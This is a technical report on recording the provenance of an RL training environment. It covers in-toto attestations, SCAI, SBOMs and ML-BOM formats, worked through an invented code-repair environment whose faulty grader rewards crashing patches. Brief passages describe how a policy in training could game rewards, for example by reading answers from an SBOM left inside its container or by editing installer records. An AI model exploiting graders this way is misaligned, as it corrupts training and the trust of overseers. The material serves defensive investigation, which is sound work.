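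Torres-Arias and colleagues examined 30 attacks and other incidents from 2010 to 2019 and concluded that three real deployments of in-toto would have stopped 25, 27 and all 30 of them. In 23 cases, the attackers hadn't stolen a key, and all three deployments would have detected the tampering. The deployments differed only on the other seven, of which the one without thresholds would have detected two. These are the designers' own judgements about past events, and the study doesn't cover a faulty grader that every authorised person approved.

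### From links to statements

A link has the same fields for every kind of step, so it is a poor fit for a claim like "these 2,000 fixes earned full reward". The later in-toto attestation framework separates the claim from the parts that identify and sign it. According to in-toto, it has four layers:

- The predicate holds the claim, in a format that depends on the kind of claim.
- The statement connects the predicate to one or more artifacts.
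- The envelope holds the encoded statement and its signatures.
- The bundle groups several attestations together.

A statement has four fields. `_type` identifies the version of the statement format, `subject` lists the artifacts and their digests, `predicateType` identifies the format of the claim, and `predicate` holds the claim itself. SLSA provenance is one predicate. The original in-toto link is another, with the step's outputs as the subject. A review has no outputs, so the reviewers' record fits better as a statement whose subject is the files they read.

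The in-toto *Statement layer specification* matches subjects by digest alone, so a file's name doesn't affect whether a statement applies to it. If a subject has digests from several algorithms, one match is enough. A training system should accept only strong algorithms, because an attacker who could forge a weak digest could attach a genuine statement to the wrong file.

A set of valid statements doesn't show that every required check took place, so someone still has to decide which statements a release needs. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that examines signed claims before an artifact enters training. It can allow the artifact, block it, or quarantine it when evidence is missing. A laboratory could put repair-env through such a gate and require, for example, a test result and two reviews.

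### Ready-made predicates that fit repair-env

The framework already has formats for much of what the maintainer needs to record.

| Predicate | Main contents | Use for repair-env |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Inputs, command and outputs of a step | Writing the tasks |
| Test result | Overall result and lists of passed and failed tests | Trying out reference fixes and wrong solutions |
| SCAI | Named properties, with optional evidence | Properties of the grader or images |
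| Vulnerability report | The scanner, its database and its findings | Known flaws in the libraries inside the images |
| Runtime trace | Processes, network connections and file accesses | What a build script did |

Vulnerability reports are harder to interpret for a training environment than for ordinary software. *Attestation format*, documentation from the security vendor Xygeni, describes reports that give the severity of each finding, the databases used and the time of the scan. Several of repair-env's images deliberately contain old versions of projects whose bugs the policy has to fix, so a scanner may list many findings that nobody intends to fix. The scanner also won't find the crash bug in grade.py, because vulnerability databases cover published software, not one maintainer's scoring script.

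A runtime trace would help detect downloads that SLSA provenance can miss. If images/build.sh fetches an archive of test helpers, the trace can show the network connection. The in-toto *runtime trace* format has separate lists for processes, network activity and file access, and the file entries can include digests.

Current tools don't always fill in all three lists. cicd-sensor's *Attestation predicate*, the documentation of a tool that monitors automated builds, describes a trace with network addresses and domain names but no file accesses. From that trace, an investigator could learn which server the build contacted but not which archive it received. The tool's developers also warn that there is no settled industry standard yet and that they expect to make breaking changes. Witness, a tool from the in-toto project, records file accesses, processes and network calls, according to slides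 from KubeCon India.

*Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (Melara, 2022) describes the most flexible of these formats. A SCAI report is a list of assertions about an artifact. Each assertion has an attribute, a short text that names a property. It can also have a target (the object with that property), the conditions under which the property holds, and a reference to evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a compiler generates an assertion that it built a library with protection against a common memory attack, and the condition is the compiler setting that turned the protection on.

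The evidence can be another attestation. For example, the maintainer could assert that grade.py rejects patches that crash the test run, and cite the signed test result as evidence.

### A test result for the fixed grader

When the maintainer releases version 1.4.1 with the corrected grade.py, the test server can try three solutions to each of the 2,000 tasks. The reference fix should earn a reward of 1. The unchanged starting files should earn 0, and so should a patch that crashes the test run. The statement could look like this:

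```
{
  "_type": "(in-toto statement, version 1)",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "repair-env 1.4.1",
    "digest": {"sha256": "c81f…"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "(in-toto test result, version 0.1)",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      {"name": "try_solutions.py",
       "digest": {"sha256": "07be…"}},
      {"name": "wrong-solutions.tar",
       "digest": {"sha256": "e2d9…"}}
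    ],
    "url": "(address of the full log)",
    "passedTests": [
      "dateparse-017/reference-fix-earns-1",
      "dateparse-017/unchanged-files-earn-0",
      "dateparse-017/crash-stops-before-judge",
      "(5,997 more)"
    ],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The subject's digest is the root hash of the release manifest, so the result applies to this exact combination of grader, tasks and images. The maintainer could list grade.py as a second subject to make the attestation easier to find, but that would imply that the result also holds when someone uses grade.py with other tasks.

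The tests need careful names. The grader passes a test when it gives a wrong solution 0, so that test belongs in `passedTests`. If the maintainer had named the test "crashing-patch", a reader might conclude that the patch itself had passed.

The crash test also has to check that grade.py stops before it calls the judge, not just that the final reward is 0. In version 1.4.0, grade.py sent crashing patches to the judge, which rejected most of them, so a test that checked only for a reward of 0 would usually have passed despite the bug.

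The 2,000 results for the reference fixes depend on the judge, which the hosting company may change the next day. The test-result format has no field for a date, so the log should include the time and the judge's replies. The result also covers only the solutions that somebody tried, so a grader that passes may still be wrong.

### What the existing predicates leave out

An investigator or a training system may need several facts about repair-env that have no field of their own in any of these formats:

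- **Reward range.** Suppose a new release changes the full reward from 1 to 100. Every advantage, as calculated from the rewards in a group, becomes 100 times larger, so repair-env could dominate a run that also uses other environments.
- **Grader version.** A test result can list grade.py under `configuration`, but nothing marks that file as the grader.
- **Judge prompt.** Changing the instructions to the judge can change rewards even if the model and the tests stay the same.
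- **Permitted network access.** A runtime trace shows the connections that a program made, but a policy in training may try others.

Tan and colleagues come closest to covering network access. They propose that publishers use a CycloneDX ML-BOM to declare the permissions an artifact needs, including outgoing connections, file access and GPU use.

In-toto's own list of predicates has grown since May 2023, when SLSA (2023) listed links, runtime traces, SBOMs, SCAI and verification summaries alongside SLSA's own provenance format. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* gives the list as of 15 June 2026, which also includes test results, vulnerability reports and releases. None of these predicates is specifically for models, datasets or training environments, although the SBOM predicates can carry a bill of materials that describes models and data. The 2026 list omits the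 runtime trace, so it may not be complete.

In June 2024, in-toto's issue list had 13 entries, and the open proposals offered little more. People had suggested predicates for open-source governance and for checks against a policy, but not for AI. Outside the project, Pedigree's *Predicate Specification* (2026) is a draft format for AI-written code that records which model wrote a commit, what instructions it had and whether a person approved the result. This could suit model-written tasks in a Git repository, but it doesn't cover how a grader scores them.

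The abstract of a talk on 6 October 2026, on OpenSSF's conference site (2026), says that SLSA, in-toto and SBOMs do not yet cover AI models, and lists "unverifiable training environments" among four problems. The speakers propose a way to attest machines, so by "environments" they appear to mean the computers that run the training, not the tasks and graders.

### A custom predicate or SCAI

Anyone can define a new predicate type by choosing a web address to identify it. Gradle, which makes a build tool, has its own types for dependencies and package repositories. A developer who wants a type to be more widely recognized can propose it to in-toto, whose maintainers vet it against published guidelines.

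The following predicate for repair-env is an illustration, not a format that in-toto has reviewed:

```
{
  "predicateType": "(the laboratory's address)/training-environment/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "taskData": {
      "tasks": 2000,
      "dataset": {"sha256": "3d70…"}
    },
    "grader": {
      "version": "1.4.1",
      "script": {"sha256": "6e13…"},
      "reward": {"minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
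    },
    "judge": {
      "model": "(the company's dated model name)",
      "weights": "unknown",
      "prompt": {"sha256": "b05a…"},
      "settings": {"temperature": 0}
    },
    "permittedNetwork": {
      "policy": ["(local package mirror)"],
      "grader": ["(the judge's address)"]
    },
    "maximumTurns": 100
  }
}
```

The subject would again be the manifest's root hash. If the judge prompt turns out to contain a mistake, an investigator can search for its digest to find every release that used it. The training system can also read `permittedNetwork` to configure each container's network access.

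The same maintainer could use SCAI instead. Two of the assertions might be:

```
"attributes": [
  {"attribute": "JUDGE_PROMPT",
   "target": {"name": "judge-prompt.txt",
              "digest": {"sha256": "b05a…"}}},
  {"attribute": "REWARD_BETWEEN_0_AND_1",
   "target": {"name": "grade.py",
              "digest": {"sha256": "6e13…"}},
   "evidence": {"name": "test result for 1.4.1",
                "digest": {"sha256": "f7c4…"}}}
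]
```

SCAI has the advantage that in-toto has already vetted it. *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI) Demos and CLI tools* (2023) provides a generator and demonstrations. SCAI's evidence field lets a reader go straight from a claim to the test behind it, which the custom predicate above doesn't allow.

Its weakness is that Melara leaves the wording of the attribute text to the people who write and read the reports. Melara's examples include "stack protected", "stack canaries = true" and "WITH_STACK_PROTECTION" for much the same property. One supplier might write REWARD_BETWEEN_0_AND_1 and another MAX_REWARD=1, and a search for either would miss the other. The maintainer could put exact values in the conditions field, which accepts any object that identifies its own format. But somebody would then have to define that format, which is most of the work of designing a custom predicate.

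SCAI is probably good enough for facts that a digest can express, such as the judge prompt and the grader script. Numbers and permissions are better in a custom predicate, because a program has to interpret them exactly. A laboratory that makes all its own environments can adopt a custom predicate immediately, but one that buys them needs its suppliers to agree on the format. Until they do, it is easier to ask them to use an agreed list of SCAI attributes.

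Either format can change in the years when an investigator may need the records. In September 2024, the in-toto project shortened the address that identifies SCAI reports (marcelamelara, 2024, *Simplify SCAI predicate TypeURI*), so a search through old attestations has to include both the old and new addresses.

New fields are riskier when they set permissions. Under in-toto's standard parsing rules, software ignores fields it doesn't recognise. Suppose version 0.2 of the custom predicate adds a `blockedAddresses` field. A training system that supports only version 0.1 would ignore the field and leave those addresses open. It is safer to block everything by default and use the predicate only to list exceptions, because an older system that ignores a new exception will allow too little access instead of too much.

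## Software bills of materials for an environment's code

Most of the software in repair-env comes from other people. The image with the date-parsing library contains a Linux distribution, a Python interpreter, the test runner pytest, the library itself and everything these need, which could easily come to 400 packages. The provenance record for that image lists only two dependencies, the base image and the Git repository. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of one of the 400 packages, the maintainer has to find out which of the 40 images contain it. Maintainers usually do this with an SBOM for each image.

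### The 2026 minimum elements

On 29 July 2026, CISA and its partners replaced the 2021 US list of minimum elements for an SBOM. Nine of the new list's 17 data fields describe the SBOM document, including its author, timestamp and the tool that generated it, and the other eight describe each component. The guidance applies to all software but creates no new legal requirements. For repair-env, the most important fields are the component hash, identifier, dependency relationship and generation context.

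The component hash is the digest of the "executable component artifact". For pytest, that artifact is most naturally the archive that the installer downloaded. The installer usually deletes the archive after unpacking it, so a tool that examines the finished image can't compute the digest. In that case, CISA tells SBOM authors to mark the value as unknown. A tool that runs during the build can compute the digest before the archive is deleted, and the maintainer may also be able to copy it from the lockfile.

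Each component needs at least one identifier that a program can look up in other databases. A common choice is the package URL, such as `pkg:pypi/pytest@8.3.4`, which gives the registry, name and version. The date-parsing library is harder to identify because the image contains commit c73e…, which may fall between two releases, and vulnerability databases mostly list released versions. CISA also accepts commit hashes as identifiers and asks SBOM authors to include every identifier they have.

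CISA defines the dependency relationship as one component needing another to operate, but then explains it as one component including another. These differ in repair-env. An image may include a text editor that no other program needs, and grade.py needs pytest, which is in the images but not in grade.py's own package. The 2021 list called only for top-level dependencies, while the new one also calls for the dependencies of dependencies.

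The generation context gives the stage at which someone made the SBOM and what data was available at the time. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) and SPDX each have their own names for these stages.

| Stage | SPDX name | CycloneDX name | What the SBOM can list for the date-parsing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the build | source | pre-build | Packages that the Dockerfile and lockfile request |
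| During the build | build | build | Exact versions and where they came from |
| After the build | analyzed | post-build | Packages that a scanner recognises in the finished image |
| In use | deployed or runtime | operations | Packages present, or loaded, during a rollout |

An SBOM generated during the build can cover data that exists only temporarily, such as the pytest archive before the installer deletes it. MITRE's *Leveraging SBOMs Throughout the Enterprise SDLC* (2026) calls this "ephemeral data". Scanning a finished image is easier, especially if somebody else built it, but it "generally requires a variety of heuristics", according to OpenSSF's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents*. Scanners mostly recognise packages by the records that installers leave. A conftest.py that a script copied into the image has no such record, so a scan may not list it.

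### How CycloneDX and SPDX record contents and dependencies

CycloneDX shows that an image contains a package by nesting one component inside the other. CycloneDX's *Component Assemblies* warns that nesting doesn't imply dependency. Dependencies go in a separate list, which refers to each component by a label called a `bom-ref`. Here is part of an invented SBOM for repair-env, with three of the image's 400 packages:

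```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "lifecycles": [{"phase": "post-build"}],
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "name": "repair-env", "version": "1.4.0"
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "bom-ref": "image-dateparse",
    "type": "container",
    "name": "repair-env/dateparse",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5d0c…"}],
    "components": [
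      {"bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/pytest@8.3.4",
       "type": "library",
       "name": "pytest", "version": "8.3.4",
       "purl": "pkg:pypi/pytest@8.3.4"},
      {"bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/pluggy@1.5.0",
       "type": "library",
       "name": "pluggy", "version": "1.5.0",
       "purl": "pkg:pypi/pluggy@1.5.0"},
      {"bom-ref": "dateparse",
       "type": "library",
       "name": "dateparse", "version": "c73e…",
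       "properties": [
         {"name": "repair-env:role", "value": "repair-target"}
       ]}
    ]
  }],
  "dependencies": [
    {"ref": "pkg:pypi/pytest@8.3.4",
     "dependsOn": ["pkg:pypi/pluggy@1.5.0"]}
  ],
  "compositions": [
    {"aggregate": "incomplete",
     "assemblies": ["image-dateparse"]}
  ]
}
```

Pytest uses pluggy to load its plugins and can't run without it. The fragment omits pytest's other dependencies. The `compositions` entry marks the list of the image's contents as incomplete. Even with all 400 packages listed, "incomplete" would be the correct value if the scanner can't identify loose files such as conftest.py. Because the list is incomplete, a library's absence from it isn't enough reason to clear the image.

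SPDX instead makes each relationship a separate record with a direction. SPDX's *RelationshipType* includes `contains` and `dependsOn`, among several dozen others. The same facts in SPDX 3.0 would look roughly like this, with shortened identifiers and without some required fields:

```
{"type": "Relationship",
 "from": "image-dateparse",
 "relationshipType": "contains",
 "to": ["pytest-8.3.4", "pluggy-1.5.0", "dateparse"]},
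{"type": "LifecycleScopedRelationship",
 "from": "pytest-8.3.4",
 "relationshipType": "dependsOn",
 "scope": "runtime",
 "to": ["pluggy-1.5.0"]}
```

Both formats can also express grade.py's need for pytest. SPDX has `hasProvidedDependency`, for something the software needs but that is assumed to be already in place. In CycloneDX, the package's SBOM can list pytest with `isExternal` set to true, along with the range of pytest versions the package accepts. The images' SBOMs give the actual versions.

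Not every producer records which components depend on which. As of December 2024, Red Hat's *Understanding SBOMs* put the dependency graph outside the scope of the company's SBOMs. Such an SBOM can show that an image contains pluggy but not that pytest needs it.

CycloneDX's `scope` field marks a component as required, optional or excluded, and "excluded" is meant for tests and other things that don't run in the finished product. For most software, pytest would be excluded, and a security team might reasonably give excluded components a lower priority. In repair-env, however, pytest helps determine the reward, so the maintainer should mark it as required.

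### Many images with overlapping contents

Suppose that 300 of the 400 packages in each image come from the same Python base image. A full list for all 40 images has 16,000 entries, of which 11,700 are repeated entries for base image packages. CISA accepts either one large SBOM or several linked ones, if the recipient can access all of them. In CycloneDX, a BOM-Link can refer to another SBOM by its serial number and version, so the maintainer could describe the base image once and link to that description for each of the 40 images.

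Linking works only if the base image's SBOM is still accurate for the images built on it. If one Dockerfile upgrades a library that came with the base, the linked SBOM lists the old version while programs in the finished image use the new one. Another image may have a different base because the tag `python:3.12` moved between builds. It is safer to scan each finished image, accept the repetition and keep the base image's SBOM as extra information about where packages came from.

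A separate SBOM per image also avoids duplicate component identifiers. CycloneDX's *Software Dependencies* recommends the package URL as a component's `bom-ref`, but each `bom-ref` must be unique within its document. If one document covers 40 images that all contain pytest 8.3.4, only one of the 40 pytest entries can use the package URL as its `bom-ref`.

The same library can also appear twice in one image, once in the system's Python installation and once in a private folder of the project under repair. CISA asks authors to list such copies separately if their details differ. An investigator needs both entries because the hidden tests may load either copy, depending on how grade.py starts pytest.

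At 400 packages each, the 20,000 images that Prime Intellect hosted would produce 8 million SBOM entries. An investigator would want these in a database that maps each package identifier to the digests of the images that contain the package. When a release changes only grade.py, just the environment's package needs a new SBOM.

### Repositories kept vulnerable on purpose

Security teams usually check SBOMs against a vulnerability database and update any components that match. But repair-env includes some old projects because they have security flaws for the policy to repair. Updating such a project, or the old libraries it needs, could remove the flaw or stop the project from running.

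Suppose a scanner finds 15 known vulnerabilities in each image's project and the project's libraries, and the same 5 in the base image every time. It reports 800 findings across the 40 images. The maintainer does not intend to fix the 600 in the projects and their libraries, and the other 200 are the 5 base image vulnerabilities, each reported 40 times.

The standard remedy for unhelpful findings is a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, in which a producer states whether a vulnerability matters in a particular product. In SPDX, a vulnerability can have the relationship `affects`, `doesNotAffect`, `fixedIn` or `underInvestigationFor` with a component. None of these means that the maintainer kept the vulnerability on purpose. The maintainer could argue that `doesNotAffect` applies because the policy can already run any command in the container, so a flaw in a date parser gives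 it no new powers. But this stops being true if someone reuses the image elsewhere, and it may already be false if the flaw lets the project's code interfere with the hidden tests. The `affects` relationship is more accurate, but on its own it won't stop the scanner from reporting the vulnerability.

The maintainer can add the missing reason with a custom property, as the fragment does with `repair-env:role`. CycloneDX allows any name and value for such a property, so the security team has to configure its own tools to use it. If they extend the role "repair-target" to the project's old libraries, set aside findings in all components with that role, and group the rest by component, 800 findings become 5.

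The filter should set aside particular vulnerabilities rather than whole components. A vulnerable library has a flaw its developers didn't intend, while a compromised one contains an attacker's code. An old library that the date parser needs could turn out to be compromised, and because it runs in the same process as the hidden tests, it could change their results. A filter that hid everything about repair targets would also hide the warning that this library was compromised.

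These records can also leak answers. CISA mentions that an SBOM can accompany an installation, which for a container might mean a file inside the image. If that file names the vulnerability the policy is supposed to find, the policy can read the answer there, so the maintainer should store SBOMs and VEX documents outside the containers.

### Packages the policy installs during a rollout

Like the release manifest, an SBOM generated at build time can't list packages that the policy installs later. Government buyers have a related concern about cloud services, which change after delivery. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* describes a US Office of Management and Budget memorandum from January 2026 that lets federal agencies adopt contract terms for requesting SBOMs. Agencies that use these terms for cloud platforms should ask about the runtime production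 environment.

A runtime SBOM would be the closest match for a rollout. SPDX describes it as generated by instrumenting a running system to record the components present, along with things like calls to outside services. But making a full one for every rollout would be wasteful. At 200 kilobytes each, the SBOMs for 4.1 million rollouts would take up about 820 gigabytes, and most would only repeat the image's contents.

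The training system can record only the image's digest and the packages the attempt added. If one attempt in ten installs three packages, and each entry takes 200 bytes, the same run produces about 250 megabytes.

One way to get these entries is to list the installed packages at the start and end of each attempt and compare the lists. This misses any package that the policy installs and then removes. The policy can also edit the installer's records, since it controls the container, or copy a function out of a library without installing anything. CISA recommends treating copied code as a dependency, but comparing package lists won't detect it. The log of a local package mirror is better evidence because the mirror runs outside the container and records every download, though it doesn't show what the policy did with the packages.

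If a mirror with fixed contents never held the compromised version, and the containers had no other network access, then no attempt in the run could have downloaded that version. The maintainer can make an SBOM of the mirror and search it in the same way as the SBOMs of the images.

The investigator also has to know where the hidden tests ran. If grade.py copies the policy's changes into a clean container before testing, the packages installed in the first container aren't copied with them. But if the policy added a library to the project's list of requirements, the clean container could install it again, possibly in a different version. The training system therefore needs to record which packages are added to each container.

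### Searching for a compromised library

Suppose researchers discover that an attacker published a malicious pluggy 1.5.0. An investigator searches the SBOMs for `pkg:pypi/pluggy@1.5.0` and finds it in 12 of repair-env's 40 images. Each image has 50 tasks, so 600 tasks could have run the attacker's code. The investigator then uses the image digests to find every release whose `images.json` lists any of them. With good SBOMs, this takes minutes, even across hundreds of environments.

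The search would be less conclusive if the attacker had replaced the file in the registry without changing the version number. Some images might then contain the genuine pluggy 1.5.0 and others the malicious one, and only the component hash could distinguish them. If the SBOMs came from scans of finished images, the hash may be recorded as "unknown". The investigator would then have to open the 12 images and compare the installed files with the genuine and malicious copies.

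Clearing the other 28 images depends on their SBOMs being complete, and the new guidance doesn't include a test for this. CISA considers such checks out of scope and suggests using binary analysis tools to look for unlisted components. Ecma International's specification doesn't define a way to verify completeness either. In an important case, the investigator could scan the 28 images again with a different tool, if someone kept them.

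The SBOMs can't show whether pluggy changed any rewards. The dependency list shows that pytest needs pluggy, so the attacker's code would have run whenever pytest ran the hidden tests in those images, but it may only have looked for passwords and left the test results alone. If the compromised package had been one that only a documentation tool needed, the tests probably wouldn't have loaded it. Even this isn't certain, because a Python package can install a small file that runs every time Python starts. To find out whether the rewards were wrong, the investigator would have to rerun the hidden tests on the policy's saved changes from those 600 tasks, using a clean copy of pluggy, and compare the results.

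## Machine-learning bills of materials and what they leave out

An SBOM of repair-env can show which images contain a faulty library, but not which models trained with those images. To find the affected checkpoints, an investigator also needs a record of what went into each model. Several groups have extended the SBOM to provide this. ML-BOM, AIBOM and "SBOM for AI" are all names for these extended SBOMs, which cover models and datasets as well as ordinary software.

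CycloneDX added the ML-BOM in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements that developers can use with any format. A training environment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three because it changes a model without becoming part of it and is both software and data.

### Models and datasets in CycloneDX

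CycloneDX introduced the ML-BOM in version 1.5. According to CycloneDX, version 1.6 became the first edition of ECMA-424 in June 2024. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7, and CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to describe models with that version.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type `machine-learning-model`, with a name, version, identifier and hashes like any other component. It can also have a `modelCard`, an object modelled on the short documents in which developers explain what a model is for and how well it works. The model card has three main parts:

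- `modelParameters` gives the model's task, architecture, learning approach and datasets, and the formats of its inputs and outputs.
- `quantitativeAnalysis` gives results on benchmarks.
- `considerations` covers intended users, limitations, fairness and effects on the natural environment, such as energy use.

Only the learning approach has a value specifically for reinforcement learning. Its `type` must be one of five values, including `supervised` and `reinforcement-learning`. CycloneDX defines reinforcement learning as learning by interacting with an environment to maximise rewards, but no field identifies the environment or describes the rewards. Checkpoints trained in repair-env 1.4.0, in the corrected version 1.4.1 and in a chess simulator could all have the same entry.

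The field also takes only one value, although a language model usually goes through several kinds of training. For example, the guide gives the approach of Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba Cloud, as `supervised`. A separate list of free-text properties gives its tuning methods as `sft` (supervised fine-tuning) and `rlhf` (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A search for models whose approach is `reinforcement-learning` would miss Qwen-7B.

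CycloneDX handles datasets better. A producer can describe a dataset inside the model card or in a separate component of type `data` that the model card references. CycloneDX recommends a separate component for most security work because it can hold the dataset's provenance, pedigree and attestations. This suits the 2,000 tasks of repair-env, and an investigator who learns of a poisoned task could search every ML-BOM for the dataset's hash. However, the model card lists training and evaluation datasets together, so the investigator can't tell whether the policy was trained on the tasks or only evaluated on them unless a description explains how the developer used them.

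The `pedigree` field also helps with tracing. It lists a model's ancestors, such as the base model it was fine-tuned from, and each ancestor can have its own ML-BOM. If a laboratory splits a run into segments, the final checkpoint's pedigree can list checkpoints from earlier segments. An investigator could then follow the ancestors back to the segment that used the faulty environment.

### The formulation record

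The best place to record a training environment in CycloneDX is `formulation`, an optional section outside the model card. CycloneDX added it in version 1.5, according to the release notes. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* describes it as a record of how something came into its present form, and gives AI model training as one of the common examples.

A formulation contains one or more formulas. In version 1.7, a formula has five parts, according to Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Formula*, the documentation of a software library for SBOMs. These are an identifier, components, services, workflows and free-text properties. Each workflow can have inputs and outputs, so one workflow can describe one run segment. Here is an invented example for the first 400 updates of the run that started from checkpoint C₀:

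```
"formulation": [{
  "workflows": [{
    "bom-ref": "segment-1",
    "uid": "segment-1",
    "name": "Updates 1-400",
    "taskTypes": ["other"],
    "inputs": [
      {"resource": {"ref": "checkpoint-0"}},
      {"resource": {"ref": "repair-env-1.4.0"}},
      {"resource": {"ref": "grade-py"}},
      {"resource": {"ref": "hosted-judge"}}
    ],
    "outputs": [
      {"type": "artifact",
       "resource": {"ref": "checkpoint-1"}}
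    ]
  }]
}]
```

Each `ref` points to an entry elsewhere in the document. The entries for the checkpoints, the package and grade.py can include digests. The judge's entry would be a service. CycloneDX services have fields such as the provider, version and network address but no field for a hash, which suits a model whose weights the maintainer has never seen.

The example also shows that the format fits only loosely. Every workflow needs a task type, and the permitted types include `build`, `test` and `deploy` but not training, so the example uses `other`. All four inputs have the same status, so a program that reads the record can find the digest of grade.py but can't tell that the file was the grader.

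CycloneDX distinguishes between a declared formula, which is for reproducing a process, and an observed formula, which describes what happened. This distinction would help if one machine in a large run loaded an old cached copy of repair-env. The declared formula would list only the configured version, while the observed formula would list both. A formula has five parts, but none is specifically for marking it as declared or observed, so the producer has to use a property or a naming convention.

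### The SPDX AI and Dataset profiles

SPDX 3.0 divides its vocabulary into profiles, which are groups of classes and fields for particular purposes. The AI profile describes a model as an `AIPackage`, a software package with extra fields such as hyperparameters, limitations, performance metrics and energy consumption. Another field, `informationAboutTraining`, holds free text about the training process. The Dataset profile describes a dataset as a `DatasetPackage`, with fields for its size, type, intended use, known biases, and how it was collected and prepared.

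Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, credit Rajbahadur and co-workers with the taxonomy behind the profiles. The taxonomy extends the earlier SPDX standard and is meant to align it with regulations such as the EU AI Act. That goal may explain why the AI profile has separate fields for personal data, safety risk, autonomy and compliance with standards, but only a single free-text field for most details of training.

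SPDX has an advantage over CycloneDX in how it connects models to data. It has two separate relationships, `trainedOn` and `testedOn`, so a reader can tell whether a model learned from a dataset. Here is part of an invented record, without some required fields:

```
{"type": "ai_AIPackage",
 "spdxId": "checkpoint-1",
 "name": "Policy after update 400",
 "ai_informationAboutTraining":
   "Reinforcement learning in repair-env 1.4.0"},
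{"type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
 "spdxId": "repair-env-tasks",
 "name": "repair-env task data 1.4.0",
 "dataset_datasetType": ["text"]},
{"type": "Relationship",
 "from": "checkpoint-1",
 "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
 "to": ["repair-env-tasks"]}
```

SPDX defines `trainedOn` for elements in general, so the relationship could also point to the whole repair-env package. It would then state that checkpoint C₁ was trained on repair-env 1.4.0, which is the most direct statement either format allows. Tools that expect a dataset there might not handle it correctly.

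A laboratory could also use SPDX's Build profile, whose `Build` class resembles SLSA provenance. Each run segment would be one build, with repair-env and the starting checkpoint as inputs, the new checkpoint as an output, and grade.py connected through the `usesTool` relationship. The `environment` field of a `Build` describes the session in which the build ran, rather than the reinforcement learning environment. SPDX 3.0 has no class, field or relationship specifically for a grader or a reward, so it does little better than CycloneDX at describing them.

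### The G7's seven clusters

The G7 list has 50 elements in seven clusters. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries published it on 12 May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission. Italy and Germany led the work, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The elements are meant to supplement the ordinary minimum elements for an SBOM, which still apply to AI systems.

| Cluster | Elements | Subject |
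|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM document: its author, version, date and tools |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, properties and training |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, hash, origin, contents and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware for running the system |
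| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational measures such as uptime |

The element closest to reinforcement learning is "Model training properties", which covers the techniques used to train a model. Its examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO and GRPO use rewards to update a model's weights. GRPO does this by comparing several attempts at the same task, much like the advantage formula for INTELLECT-3. DPO learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and standard DPO needs no grader during training.

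None of the 50 elements covers the environment that produced the attempts, the grader that scored them or the reward it gave. Suppose one laboratory trains a model with GRPO in repair-env 1.4.0, where some crashed test runs earn full reward, and another does the same in version 1.4.1. Both can truthfully enter "GRPO" and satisfy the element, but neither record would include the environment version, which is the difference that matters to an investigator. The group suggests linking to a document such as a model card for this element, so the version might appear there, but someone would have to read every linked document to find it.

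The "infrastructure software" element covers only what is required to deliver and run the system, and the finished model runs without repair-env. "Model description" comes closer because it can list a model's dependencies, including packages, libraries and development frameworks. A developer could add the repair-env package to that list.

The datasets cluster applies to the whole life cycle of a model, so it clearly covers repair-env's task data. "Dataset provenance" includes the methods used to create synthetic data, which fits tasks written by a language model. The cluster could also be stretched to cover the grader. "Dataset dependency relationship" covers the software used to create or maintain a dataset, such as labelling tools, and if a developer saves the rollouts as a dataset, grade.py is the program that labelled them. This reading is reasonable, but few developers would arrive at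 it independently, so an investigator couldn't count on finding graders there.

The hosted judge is harder to fit in because the models cluster covers models that the AI system uses, and the judge was used only in training. The G7 group also defines only two relationships between components, in which one component includes another or is largely derived from it. Neither describes how a checkpoint relates to repair-env, because the checkpoint doesn't include repair-env and derives mainly from the pretrained model.

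### Three ways to record the grader

None of the formats has a field for a grader, so each developer has to choose where to record it. That choice determines which questions an investigator can answer later. CycloneDX allows at least three ways to record the faulty grade.py from version 1.4.0.

The maintainer could list the script as an application component in the ML-BOM of the trained model:

```
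{
  "type": "application",
  "bom-ref": "grade-py",
  "name": "grade.py",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "d94e…"}]
}
```

This entry has its own digest, so an investigator can find every ML-BOM that lists the faulty file. The dependency graph can also include the entry and show that grade.py needs pytest. But a reader can't tell that the application is a grader, or even that the developer used it in training. It could equally be a tool that the finished model calls. Adding it to the model's dependencies would make the confusion worse, because in CycloneDX a dependency is something a component needs to work.

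Alternatively, the maintainer could pack grade.py into one archive with the tasks and hidden tests and describe the archive as a dataset:

```
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "repair-env-data",
  "name": "repair-env tasks, tests and grader",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "72fb…"}],
  "data": [{"type": "dataset"}]
}
```

The model card can refer to this entry in its list of datasets, which links the model to the environment without custom fields. But the digest covers the whole archive, so each release with the faulty grade.py has a different digest. A search for 72fb… finds only the models that used 1.4.0, and the investigator would need the release manifests to get the other digests. Vulnerability tools may also ignore code inside a dataset.

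The easiest method is a free-text property on the model itself:

```
"properties": [
  {"name": "repair-env:grader-sha256",
   "value": "d94e…"}
]
```

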